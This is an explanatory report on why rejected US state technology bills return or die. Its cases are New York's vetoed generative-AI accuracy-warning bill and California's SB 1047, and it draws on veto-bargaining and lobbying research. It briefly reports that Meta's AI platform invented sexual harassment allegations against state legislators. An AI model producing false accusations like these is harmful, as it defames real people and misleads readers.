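# Why rejected technology bills return or disappear, and what this means for AI safety legislation

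## How a bill is rejected and how it can come back

In nearly every American state, a bill becomes law when both chambers of the legislature pass it and the governor signs it. Many bills fail. Legislators reintroduce some of them in a later year, occasionally word for word. A few of these become law while others fail every time, and it is unclear why. The difference may be partly due to legislative momentum, meaning the recorded votes, willing author, tested text, allies and public attention that a proposal keeps from a failed attempt. It may also depend on organised backers, which are the unions, companies, trade bodies and advocacy groups that pay staff or lobbyists to keep pushing for a bill.

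In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill on generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content. The bill would have required anyone who owns, licenses or operates such a system to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored it after Meta's AI platform invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators in 2024, including the two of them, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

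This bill was a second attempt. An earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but was awaiting a final Assembly vote when the legislature adjourned, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. They then weakened it by cutting the penalty from $25,000 to $1,000 per violation and removing a duty to warn that output may be "inappropriate", according to the law firm note Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill in January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) gives the Senate vote of 9 March as 57 to 2.

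Business groups wanted more concessions than legislators had made. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, an opposition memo, asked for an exemption for tools that a company uses only internally, and for a notice only where inaccuracy could do real harm. In August 2026 a letter from CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, requested a veto, partly because the First Amendment limits the state's power to compel speech. Some of the letter attacked wording that legislators had already removed. The same month the American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), another veto request, objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice". Hochul used the same phrase in her veto message, and argued that the bill covered artistic content never meant to be factual and might be unconstitutional. The phrase is common in lobbying, so her use of it proves little, but her objections were largely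 the ones business groups had raised with her.

Vanel told WXXI News that he hopes for a compromise when the legislature returns in 2027, and that if the disagreement is over "the how", he "can talk to the governor about that". He has some reason for hope, because Hochul said she supports guardrails on AI and, within days of the veto, signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots (WAMC, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). As of December 2026, the bill is dead and has no successor.

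### Where a bill can die

Most bills die less publicly than that one. A new bill goes first to a committee of legislators, and the chair can decline to schedule a hearing. Nobody then votes on the bill, so a later attempt starts without a record of support. In California, bills that would cost the state money must also get through an appropriations committee. The Senate's appropriations committee decides in secret to kill hundreds of bills a year, often at the urging of the governor's administration, according to a CalMatters analysis in the San Mateo Daily Journal in October 2025. Some bills that appear to die in the legislature therefore die because the governor opposes them, even though there is no veto on record.

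A bill that leaves committee goes to the floor, where the full chamber can vote it down or run out of time to vote on it. If the bill passes, the second chamber repeats the whole procedure. The New York bill expired at this stage in 2024, after a majority of the Senate had voted for it.

The governor acts last, and in New York often bargains before deciding. Legislators agree to "chapter amendments", which are changes to the bill in return for a signature. For example, WXXI News' *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Senator Julia Salazar's prison bill would have expanded the State Commission of Correction from three members to six, but under Governor Hochul's amendments the commission gained two part-time members instead. Where such bargaining is normal, a veto can mean that the two sides could not agree on changes, rather than that the governor rejects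 the bill's aim.

### Why vetoes stand

Since 1993, California's governors have vetoed an average of 17.6% of the bills that reached them, according to figures compiled by the lobbyist Chris Micheli (2025) in *California Bills*. The annual rate ranged from 6% in 2003 to 35% in 2008. Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019, has stayed below the average every year. He vetoed 189 of 1,206 bills in 2024 (16%) and 123 of 917 in 2025 (13%).

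A legislature can make a vetoed bill law by overriding the veto. In California that takes two thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Most vetoed bills have already passed by that margin. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than two thirds. Yet the legislature overrode none of the 8,710 vetoes that the Senate's research office counted over four decades, as Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021) reported.

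Sources disagree on whether the California legislature last overrode a veto in 1979 or 1980 because the two dates refer to different kinds of veto. According to *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024), the legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979, on a measure restricting the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. It last overrode a line-item veto, in which the governor strikes out a single spending item, in February 1980. The 1979 date is the relevant one for the bills discussed here.

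CalMatters also states, incorrectly, that the legislature has not attempted an override since 1979. In 1994 the Senate voted 27 to 12 to override Governor Pete Wilson's veto of a bill on deporting prisoners, but the Assembly declined to follow (Los Angeles Times, *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*). Another Senate attempt failed 13 to 22 in January 2012 (Vassar, 2012, *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override*). The legislature also has a formal opportunity to override vetoes every year. In mid-January 2026, the *Senate Third Reading Packet* from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed vetoes from 2025 among the Senate's business.

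Until the Democrats' victory in 2012, no party had held the two thirds of both chambers needed to override a California governor's veto on its own for almost eight decades, according to Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018). That no longer explains why legislators leave the override unused, and current explanations include the risk of retaliation. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, told CalMatters that a governor who has lost an override tends to issue more vetoes, especially against the members who voted for it. An override would also need the support of the party's leaders, who can replace a member who rebels alone. In NSPR's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* (2015), former Assembly Speaker John Pérez blamed term limits for shifting power to the governor and compared the override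 to a muscle that wastes away without use.

Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. If he is right, a lopsided vote is weak evidence of support, because a member who privately dislikes a bill but doesn't want to offend the union or company behind it can vote yes and rely on the governor to veto it. In 2015 a bill to let terminally ill patients use experimental drugs passed the two chambers 76 to 2 and 40 to 0, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it and the legislature did not override him. New York's 57 to 2 vote for the warning bill calls for some of the same caution. It shows that the bill can pass again, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard anyone will fight for it.

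### The ways back

Since an override is not a practical option, supporters of a vetoed bill have to start again, most simply by reintroducing the same text. They may do this for years. Hochul vetoed a change to New York's wrongful death law for the fourth time in December 2025, WXXI News reported. In California, Newsom vetoed bills requiring diversity audits of the governor's appointees six years in a row, according to CalMatters' June 2025 article *Zombie bills*.

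If a governor vetoes a bill for being too broad, a narrower version has a better chance. California Assemblymember Ash Kalra wanted to stop foreign labour contractors from exploiting the workers they recruit. After a veto, he narrowed his bill to cover only farmworkers, and Governor Newsom signed it in 2025. By Kalra's count in the San Mateo Daily Journal, the effort had taken seven years. California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, also came back in narrower form after its veto in 2024.

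The content of a rejected bill can also become law through the budget or a ballot initiative. In 2024, Newsom vetoed tax relief on settlement payments to wildfire victims, saying that such provisions belonged in the annual budget. Assemblymember Tom Lackey reintroduced his bill anyway, but hoped the governor's budget proposal would make it unnecessary. In states that allow citizens' initiatives, such as California, supporters can gather signatures to put a law directly to the voters, without needing the governor's approval.

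A governor can also act alone, by executive order. New York's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres in 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a milder one by executive order, for up to a year. She made it part of her re-election campaign, and in late November the stricter bill was still waiting for her decision, WAMC reported. Such an order immediately gives the bill's supporters some of what they want, but they may lose the bill because the governor can argue that the state has already acted.

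A bill's defeat in one state need not settle the issue elsewhere. On 20 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a ban on three food additives, but California prohibits all three from January 2027 and the federal Food and Drug Administration has banned one of them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State's Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026). Manufacturers that sell nationally may well change their recipes despite the veto. Supporters in New York expect the bill to return in January, according to WAMC's *Hochul plans to veto bill that would have banned three food additives* (2026).

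Supporters of a vetoed bill can also wait for a new governor, and unions usually outlast governors. Newsom had vetoed California's bills against driverless trucks twice by 2025, and their supporters told CalMatters that they would keep bringing them back until he or the next governor signed one.

With so many routes, a comparison of cases needs a rule for what counts as the same bill. This report calls a later bill a successor if it takes up the rejected bill's aim and a substantial part of its content, regardless of its number or author. New York's 2025 warning bill is a successor, and the New York State Senate's page *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) lists the 2024 texts as earlier versions. The bill stalled in the Assembly in June 2025 and passed in January 2026, but this does not count as a return because the two-year session was still running and the bill had never died. The ban on AI toys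 is not a successor to the warning bill because it shares only its subject, not its content. Hochul's data centre order has roughly the same aim as the legislature's bill, but it is not a bill, so it counts as a partial win by another route.

### How many vetoed bills return

CalMatters found that at least 80 of the more than 2,000 bills California legislators introduced in 2025 were similar or identical to ones that Newsom or a previous governor had vetoed. Its reporters identified them by searching the legislature's official bill analyses for mentions of an earlier veto. Prominent labour groups supported about a quarter of the revived bills, and business backed almost as many. CalMatters warns that the total is probably too low, since the search missed any bill whose analysis didn't mention the veto. The count also leaves out dozens of revived bills that had died before reaching a governor.

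Of the roughly 2,000 new bills, 80, or 4%, revive an old veto. This is not the share of vetoed bills that come back, because nearly all of the 2,000 are proposals that no governor had ever rejected. Finding that share would require following a set of vetoed bills, such as the 189 from 2024, through the next two-year session to see how many were revived. CalMatters worked backwards from the new bills, and its 80 descend from vetoes of many different years. If all of them had come from 2024, the return rate would be 42%. The same 80 bills equal 10% of the 808 vetoes in Micheli's table for Newsom's first six years. Neither figure measures the actual return rate, and the gap between them shows how little one can infer about it from the 80 bills alone.

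CalMatters concludes that a dead bill is especially likely to return if "big money interests" want it. That may be true, but showing it would also require the share of all vetoed bills that had such support, which the count doesn't include. If a quarter of all vetoed bills had labour support and another quarter had business support, the same shares as among the bills that returned, then that support made no difference to which bills came back.

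The article's individual stories are more suggestive. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let California's attorney general block the sale of health care companies to for-profit investors, saying it was unnecessary. The California Medical Association, the physicians' lobby, co-sponsored a successor in 2025. (In California a sponsor is the outside organisation that proposes a bill and lobbies for it.) The new bill, SB 351, dropped the power to block sales but kept nearly identical language forbidding investors to interfere with doctors' professional judgment. The association had found a new author for its 2025 bill in Christopher Cabaldon, a first-year senator. The association had given legislators at least $3.5 million since 2015. The Senate passed the bill within months.

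According to CalMatters, James Gallagher, the Republican leader in the Assembly, had no such organisation behind him. He had been unable to visit his dying aunt during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he wrote a bill giving families a legal right to visit relatives in health care facilities during pandemics. The bill reached Newsom in 2024, and he vetoed it, saying that existing policy struck the right balance and the bill would cause confusion. Gallagher reintroduced it in 2025, but it did not get a hearing.

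The contrast fits the view that organised backers keep bills alive, but other differences may also explain it. Gallagher belongs to a small minority party in a legislature that Democrats control, and the physicians had given up the most far-reaching part of their bill. Even well-funded, organised backers did not always get a signature. In 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills for the second time, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. One was a union's bill on farmworkers' compensation claims for heat illness. Another, on nursing degrees at community colleges, had the support of nurses' unions, hospitals and the colleges. The backers of these two bills were strong enough to get them through the legislature twice, but Newsom called both "nearly identical" to what he had rejected before and gave the same reasons.

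## What research says about vetoes, lobbying and copied bills

The supporters of the farmworker and nursing bills already knew Newsom's objections when they sent him much the same text again. Political scientists have several explanations for this. Most of their evidence comes from Congress and the president, who bargain over bills under rules broadly similar to California's.

### Veto bargaining

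The standard theory treats a veto as a move in a negotiation. The legislature makes an offer, which the executive can accept or refuse but not amend. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) traces the idea to a 1978 model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. Charles Cameron extended it to repeated offers in his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000).

Suppose every version of a law has a place on a scale of strictness, with current law at 0 and the legislature's ideal at 9. Everyone judges a version only by its distance from their own ideal. The legislature cannot override a veto, as is the case in practice in California. A reluctant governor, whose ideal is 3, will sign anything up to 6, because a bill at 6 is as far from his ideal as current law is. A flexible governor, whose ideal is 5, will sign anything up to 10. The table shows how far each outcome is from each party's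 ideal, so lower numbers are better.

| | No change (0) | Bill at 6 | Bill at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature (wants 9) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Reluctant governor (wants 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Flexible governor (wants 5) | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If the legislature knew which governor it faced, it would send 6 to the reluctant one and 9 to the flexible one, and there would be no vetoes. Cameron and McCarty cite a proof by David Primo (2002) that a fully informed legislature makes the same offer however many times it can try again. In this theory, vetoes come from the legislature's uncertainty about which governor it faces. A governor who never vetoes anything may still be powerful, because the reluctant governor would move the law from 9 to 6 without using his veto.

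Now suppose the legislature doesn't know whether the governor is flexible or reluctant, and it can send only one bill. Either type of governor would sign a bill at 6, which would leave the legislature 3 away from its goal. A flexible governor would also sign a bill at 9, which meets the goal exactly, but a reluctant one would veto it and leave the legislature 9 away. If π is the probability that the governor is reluctant, sending a bill at 9 leaves the legislature 9π away on average, which is better than 3 when π is below one third.

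A second chance makes the gamble more attractive. If a reluctant governor vetoes 9, the legislature can return with 6, which he signs. But the bill may never return, perhaps because the session ends or its author moves on. Cameron and McCarty call this a breakdown and write its probability as ρ. Opening with 9 now leaves the legislature π × [3(1 − ρ) + 9ρ] away on average, which beats the safe 3 if π is below 1/(1 + 2ρ). If half of all vetoed bills fail to return, the legislature should open with 9 unless it thinks the governor is more likely to be reluctant than flexible.

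### Why a veto reveals less than it seems to

All of this assumes that the flexible governor signs 9 when it reaches him. He prefers 9 to no law, but he would like a weaker bill at 6 even better. Signing 9 leaves him 4 away from his ideal. A veto leaves him 1 away if the bill returns at 6 and 5 away if it doesn't return. On average, he ends up 5 − 4r away after a veto, where r is the chance that the bill returns at 6. That average is less than 4 when r is above 25%, so he then gains by vetoing a bill he would be willing to sign. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

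Legislators can work this out too, so they should not treat a veto as proof that the governor is reluctant. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that he is. If flexible governors always signed 9, a veto would prove that he was reluctant. But suppose flexible governors veto it half the time. Out of 100 governors, the 20 reluctant ones and 40 of the 80 flexible ones would then veto 9. Only 20 of those 60 are reluctant, so a veto raises the legislators' estimate from 20% to 33%. At that point, sending 9 again is, on average, exactly as good for them as retreating to 6. If flexible governors vetoed 9 every time, the estimate would stay at 20% and the legislature should insist on 9, so bluffing can work only if flexible governors sometimes sign 9.

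When a governor vetoes a broad bill and signs a narrower one a year later, the record doesn't show whether the narrowing was necessary. It may have been, but a governor who was willing to compromise could have acted the same way, and he might have signed the original if the legislature had sent it again. His veto message is weak evidence either way, since a governor who is bluffing has every reason to sound like one who isn't. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, by Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, quotes a veto message promising a signature once Congress had "appropriately addressed these concerns". Legislators can learn from such a promise which bill will pass, but not whether they could have got more.

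In this theory, organised backers matter because they reduce the risk that bargaining breaks down after a veto. Cameron and McCarty describe minor bills as brittle, meaning that they seldom return after a veto, while powerful advocates keep important ones on the agenda. From this Cameron predicts that important bills are more likely to be vetoed, to pass again afterwards and to be vetoed a second time, and that legislators will concede less on them. A flexible governor risks little by vetoing a bill if he is confident that a union will bring it back. Strong backing may therefore help to cause the veto as well as the bill's return. If so, one cannot measure a backer's value just by checking whether its vetoed bills come back, because some of them would have become law the first time with a weaker backer.

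### What happened to vetoed bills in Congress

In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron tested the theory on the 434 vetoes that presidents issued between 1945 and 1992. He found that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. Congress and the president went through several rounds of bargaining many times, mostly over the most consequential legislation. Lesser bills generally died after a veto, which he attributes to the difficulty of securing time for another debate and vote.

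In a chapter summary from the book, Cameron says that chains of vetoes are relatively common and that concessions often occur along them. Wikisum's *Cameron* reports that 80% of re-passed bills contained some concession. That figure comes from old student notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy, so the exact number is uncertain. It also covers only bills that Congress passed again, so it does not show how many vetoed bills a concession would have saved.

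The clearest example of such haggling is a 1959 housing bill, which Gilmour describes in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. President Eisenhower vetoed it twice, without clearly threatening to do so either time. Congress scaled it back after each veto, and he signed the third version.

The federal findings do not fully apply to California. Newsom's veto rate of 13% to 16% is several times the federal one, even though his own party controls the legislature and the theory predicts few vetoes when the executive and legislature want similar things. Congress also tried to override about half of the vetoes it could have overridden, and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts, so a president, unlike a California governor, has to consider whether his veto will hold. Thad Kousser suggests that legislators pass some bills expecting the governor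 to veto them, which would explain a high veto rate better than repeated miscalculation does. Legislators who never wanted such a bill would also have no reason to offer concessions the next time.

### Bills written for a veto

Gilmour disputes that uncertainty causes most vetoes. If it did, he argues, observers should have been unsure when a bill passed whether the president would veto it. He checked newspaper coverage from the time of passage for every vetoed bill from six Congresses in which the president's opponents held the majority. Excluding minor bills left 78 cases. In 30, reporters or other observers treated the veto as certain, and in another 17 the president had threatened one without wavering. Only 13 bills, or 17%, passed amid real doubt about a veto.

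Gilmour then checked whether presidents carried out their threats. Of 86 fairly important and contested bills that became law in the same Congresses, only one had passed under a veto threat. Congress evidently had reason to take the threats seriously, yet it still passed bills that presidents had threatened to veto. Building on work by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, Gilmour argues that the majority often wanted the veto. Legislators could send a popular bill to a president who was sure to reject it, then blame him at the next election. Gilmour judged that 28 of the 78 vetoes fit this description.

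Gilmour also examined twelve cases from Eisenhower to Clinton in which one president vetoed two bills on nearly the same subject. Cameron's theory should fit these cases best, yet observers had predicted both vetoes in seven of them and found some room for doubt in only four. Congress sometimes made small concessions the second time, but Gilmour points out that these could also help the majority look reasonable.

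Gilmour's evidence weakens the idea that legislatures provoke vetoes by mistake. It is less of a challenge to the idea that the veto power changes laws, because much of the bargaining happens before a bill passes. Guenther and Kernell report in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* that the White House threatened to veto 844 bills to set up or renew federal programmes between 1985 and 2016. More than three quarters failed before reaching the president, and presidents signed 133 of the 186 that did reach them. That many signatures seems to conflict with Gilmour's finding that presidents mean their threats, but he counted only threats that were still standing at the final vote. Congress may have removed the offending parts of many bills before then. In California, the appropriations committees probably remove some disputed provisions in a similar way, through their secret decisions.

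More recently, members of Congress have passed the same doomed bills over and over. *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) gives the example of the House Republicans who voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of President Obama's health care law. Obama was certain to block the bills, and successive versions offered him nothing. Republicans would hardly have needed 54 votes just to blame him. Cameron and Gibson suggest that they were addressing the donors, activists and primary voters on their own side who wanted proof that they would act if they gained power.

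Parties sometimes keep such promises. Democrats passed a family and medical leave bill that President George H. W. Bush was sure to veto, campaigned on it in 1992, and enacted it within weeks of taking the White House. Republicans won the presidency in 2016, but their repeal of the Affordable Care Act failed in the Senate the following summer. Some of the earlier votes for repeal had been easy to cast because President Obama was sure to veto it.

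Concessions therefore help show what a returning bill's supporters want. If the new version meets some of the objections that defeated the old one, its supporters are probably trying to get it signed. If it returns unchanged to the same governor, they may believe he was bluffing, or they may want something other than his signature.

### Why backers try again

A bill can also return because trying again costs its backers little compared with what they stand to gain. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests are much better placed to keep trying than others. Imagine a rule that costs ten million consumers $1 a year each and earns five companies $2 million a year each, so that the total loss equals the total gain. No consumer will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, especially since she would benefit from other people's efforts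 whether or not she joined in. But each company can profitably hire a lobbyist even if the other four do nothing.

Large groups do organise, and Olson's explanation was that they offer members something outsiders can't get. His examples included trade unions that controlled access to jobs and a medical association that gave its members journals and help against malpractice suits. Once such an organisation exists for other reasons, it can also lobby. Outside funding is another way to organise. Jack Walker's survey of American interest groups (1983) found that foundations and wealthy individuals pay for many groups that represent thinly spread interests. These groups can also persist, but they depend more on a donor's continued interest than on members' dues.

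Suppose the backer of a failed bill tries again whenever the chance of success multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost of another attempt. If the benefit is 100 and the cost is 2, a 3% chance is enough, since 3% of 100 is 3. If the benefit is only 10, the chance has to be above 20%. A bill's return year after year therefore doesn't show that it is close to passing, because a backer with enough to gain will keep trying even when the chance in any given year is very small.

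Persistence is therefore weak evidence that a bill will succeed soon, though it can still be worthwhile over a long period. If a backer has an independent 3% chance each year, it needs 23 attempts for an even chance of winning once. At 2 per attempt, it will have spent 46 by then to win something worth 100. A union or trade body can plan over 23 years, but few individual legislators can, particularly where term limits apply.

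Legislative momentum lowers the cost in this rule. If a tested text and a willing author cut the cost of another try from 2 to 0.5, the backer with a benefit of 10 will return at any chance of passage above 5%, instead of 20%. More bills then come back, but the extra ones are less likely to pass. A failed attempt could thus make a return much more likely without making success any more likely. Showing that momentum helps bills become law would require evidence that it also raised the chance of passage, for instance because opponents dropped their objections or legislators who had voted yes once felt bound to do so again.

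### How much money decides

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the broadest test of whether the side with more money wins, as Olson's work might suggest. The researchers worried that earlier studies had relied on memorable fights, so they drew a random sample of what lobbyists in Washington were doing. They picked organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 2,221 advocates, and followed each issue for about four years.

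According to the University of Chicago Press's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Frank Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, that he and his colleagues were "all shocked" to find no correlation between the money spent and which side won.

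Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of a side's success. This helps explain why money seems to matter so little. When nothing changed, the defenders got what they wanted, regardless of what either side had spent. An issue typically had just two sides, one seeking a change and the other resisting it, and both often had large resources. The existing law also reflects earlier victories. In AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, Baumgartner said of wealthy interests that "if they really wanted something, they probably already have it".

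Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the positions of about 30 leading interest groups and ten industries predicted policy outcomes far better than public opinion did. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares this with Baumgartner's seemingly opposite result. Both can be true, because Gilens and Page studied a small top tier of organisations on questions prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared the richer side with the poorer side across everything lobbyists worked on, much of it obscure.

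Neither study shows that a bill can do without an organised backer. Baumgartner's sample included only issues that at least one organisation was lobbying on, so a proposal without one, like James Gallagher's visiting bill, could hardly have appeared in it. The Cato Institute's review of the book noted its argument that money assures a place in the contest even if it doesn't bring victory, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from the agenda altogether. It is quite possible that a bill can rarely keep returning without a backer, but that a richer backer adds little to its chance of passing.

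Policy change depended more on time than on money. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, according to a passage quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute's reviewer suspected that a longer study would have found change on more than half of the issues. This favours organisations that can wait, although some issues would also have changed because of events that no lobbyist controlled.

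### Waiting for the right moment

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point for identifying those events. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on their preferred solutions for years, often before anyone in power is looking for one. Then a disaster draws attention to a problem, or an election brings in someone sympathetic, and a proposal can get through for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. People who start drafting a proposal only when the window opens are usually too late to use it.

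On this view, a bill that fails for nine years may pass in the tenth because its backers kept it ready until the governor changed, even if it gained no support in between. The large reforms in Baumgartner's sample fit this pattern, since AlterNet reports that a change of president explained them far more often than campaign contributions or hiring lobbyists did. Family leave fits too, as it became law soon after Bill Clinton replaced Bush.

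A weakness of this idea is that windows are much easier to see afterwards. People can say a scandal opened a window if a bill then passes, and that the window was too small if the bill fails. The idea is easier to test on events that observers can date without knowing whether the bill passed, such as a change of governor or a ballot measure qualifying for the next election, but the test must also include bills that still failed after such events.

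### How bills spread between states

A bill's supporters may also look for a chance to pass it in another state. Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) distinguishes four ways this happens. Legislators may learn from the results of a law elsewhere. They may adopt or avoid a law because they compete with neighbouring places for business. They may imitate a place they admire without asking whether its law worked. Or a higher level of government may coerce them, for instance through preemption, where its law displaces theirs.

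Shipan and Volden tested these ideas on three kinds of smoking restriction in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for all four. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect. Larger cities learned more from others, imitated less and worried less about losing business to their neighbours. Each effect may well differ in strength for state laws on technology companies, because state legislatures differ from city councils and restaurants can't easily move.

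An earlier article by the same two authors, from 2006, examined whether local smoking laws made a statewide law more or less likely. They made one more likely where the legislature was professional or health groups were strong. Elsewhere they made one less likely, apparently because they relieved the pressure to act. A partial success can therefore help or hinder a larger bill, depending on whether anyone is organised to press for the rest.

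Adoption dates can show that one state followed another, but not whose text it used. Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa (2015) compared the wording of state laws on self-defence and on insurance coverage for abortion with each other and with model bills, which an organisation writes for introduction in many legislatures. They found that model bills were at the centre of the network of similar texts and played a more important role than the states that had acted first. However, the best-known model bill on self-defence was itself based on a 2005 Florida law, so states that copied it were also indirectly copying Florida.

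Matthew Burgess and colleagues (2016) built a tool that searches for shared passages across hundreds of thousands of state bills. They reported 45,405 instances of text shared between two state bills and 14,137 of text shared between a state bill and a model bill. The first number is higher partly because there were many more state bills than model bills to compare. Still, the totals show that legislators take a good deal of language directly from one another, so Garrett and Jansa's two policies may not be typical.

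Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) compared state bills with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and mostly conservative state legislators write bills together. He found that legislators relied on the model bills most when they had little capacity to write their own, because they had few staff or served part-time, and when they already sympathised with business. California's legislature is full-time and well staffed, so its members probably copy fewer model bills outright. But California bills can also come from outside sponsors, and a text that a union or trade body writes for a single legislator would not match any published model.

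The largest count of copied bills comes from *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), a two-year investigation by journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. They used software to compare nearly a million state bills with known model texts. Over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, about 1% of the bills examined. More than 2,100 of these, or roughly 21%, became law. That rate alone doesn't show that copying helps bills pass. We would also need to know how often similar bills with original wording passed in the same legislatures.

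All these counts measure shared wording, so they miss ideas that a legislator takes from another state and has redrafted from scratch. Two bills may also match because the same organisation gave the text to both bills' sponsors, neither of whom had heard of the other. It is therefore hard to credit a state with influence just because its wording appears elsewhere.

A rejected bill is a problem for theories of diffusion because it never took effect, so other states have no results to learn from. But they can still learn about the politics, such as which companies objected and which concessions satisfied them. The bill's text is also public, so an organisation that lost in one state can take it to another with little extra effort. The reintroduction rule implies that it should do so even where the bill is unlikely to pass.

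## California's AI safety bill, vetoed in 2024 and signed in narrower form in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener authored both bills and Newsom was governor for both, so a change of author or governor doesn't explain the different result.

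### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

According to the legislature's summary of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), before training a covered model a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause a critical harm or materially help someone cause one. This ban could have kept a finished product off the market, while the protocol and shutdown rules only required preparation.

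From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and let him read the full protocol and the auditor's report. The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that violated it, but it gave individuals no right to sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum penalty for any covered model would have been at least $10 million.

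Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the definition of a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

### Supporters, opponents and votes

CalCompute has little to do with catastrophes, and it seems to have entered the bill through a deal between supporters. Scott Alexander, a blogger who backed SB 1047, described the campaign in Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources from his own side. Three outside groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety is a research and advocacy group run by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Encode Justice is a youth movement that teenagers had founded about four years earlier. The third, Economic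 Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI, and CalCompute was its idea.

The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, his company xAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came to view it favourably after Wiener addressed some of the company's criticisms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress. Each side accused the other of misleading the public. Supporters and opponents agreed on neutral wording for a poll, which found that 62% of Californians favoured the bill and 25% opposed it.

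The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Alexander gives slightly different totals, perhaps from an early count, since members can add or change votes after the roll call.

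These margins were weak by Californian standards, since most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had cleared two thirds in both chambers. SB 1047 got 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the two thirds needed for an override, and about 16 members didn't vote. In the Senate, eight more members voted no in August than in May, although Wiener had made concessions in between.

### Newsom's reasons

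Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who supported the bill, reprinted the veto message in full in his newsletter, thezvi. In it, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature on another approach. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large model doing even basic tasks. He added that any regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

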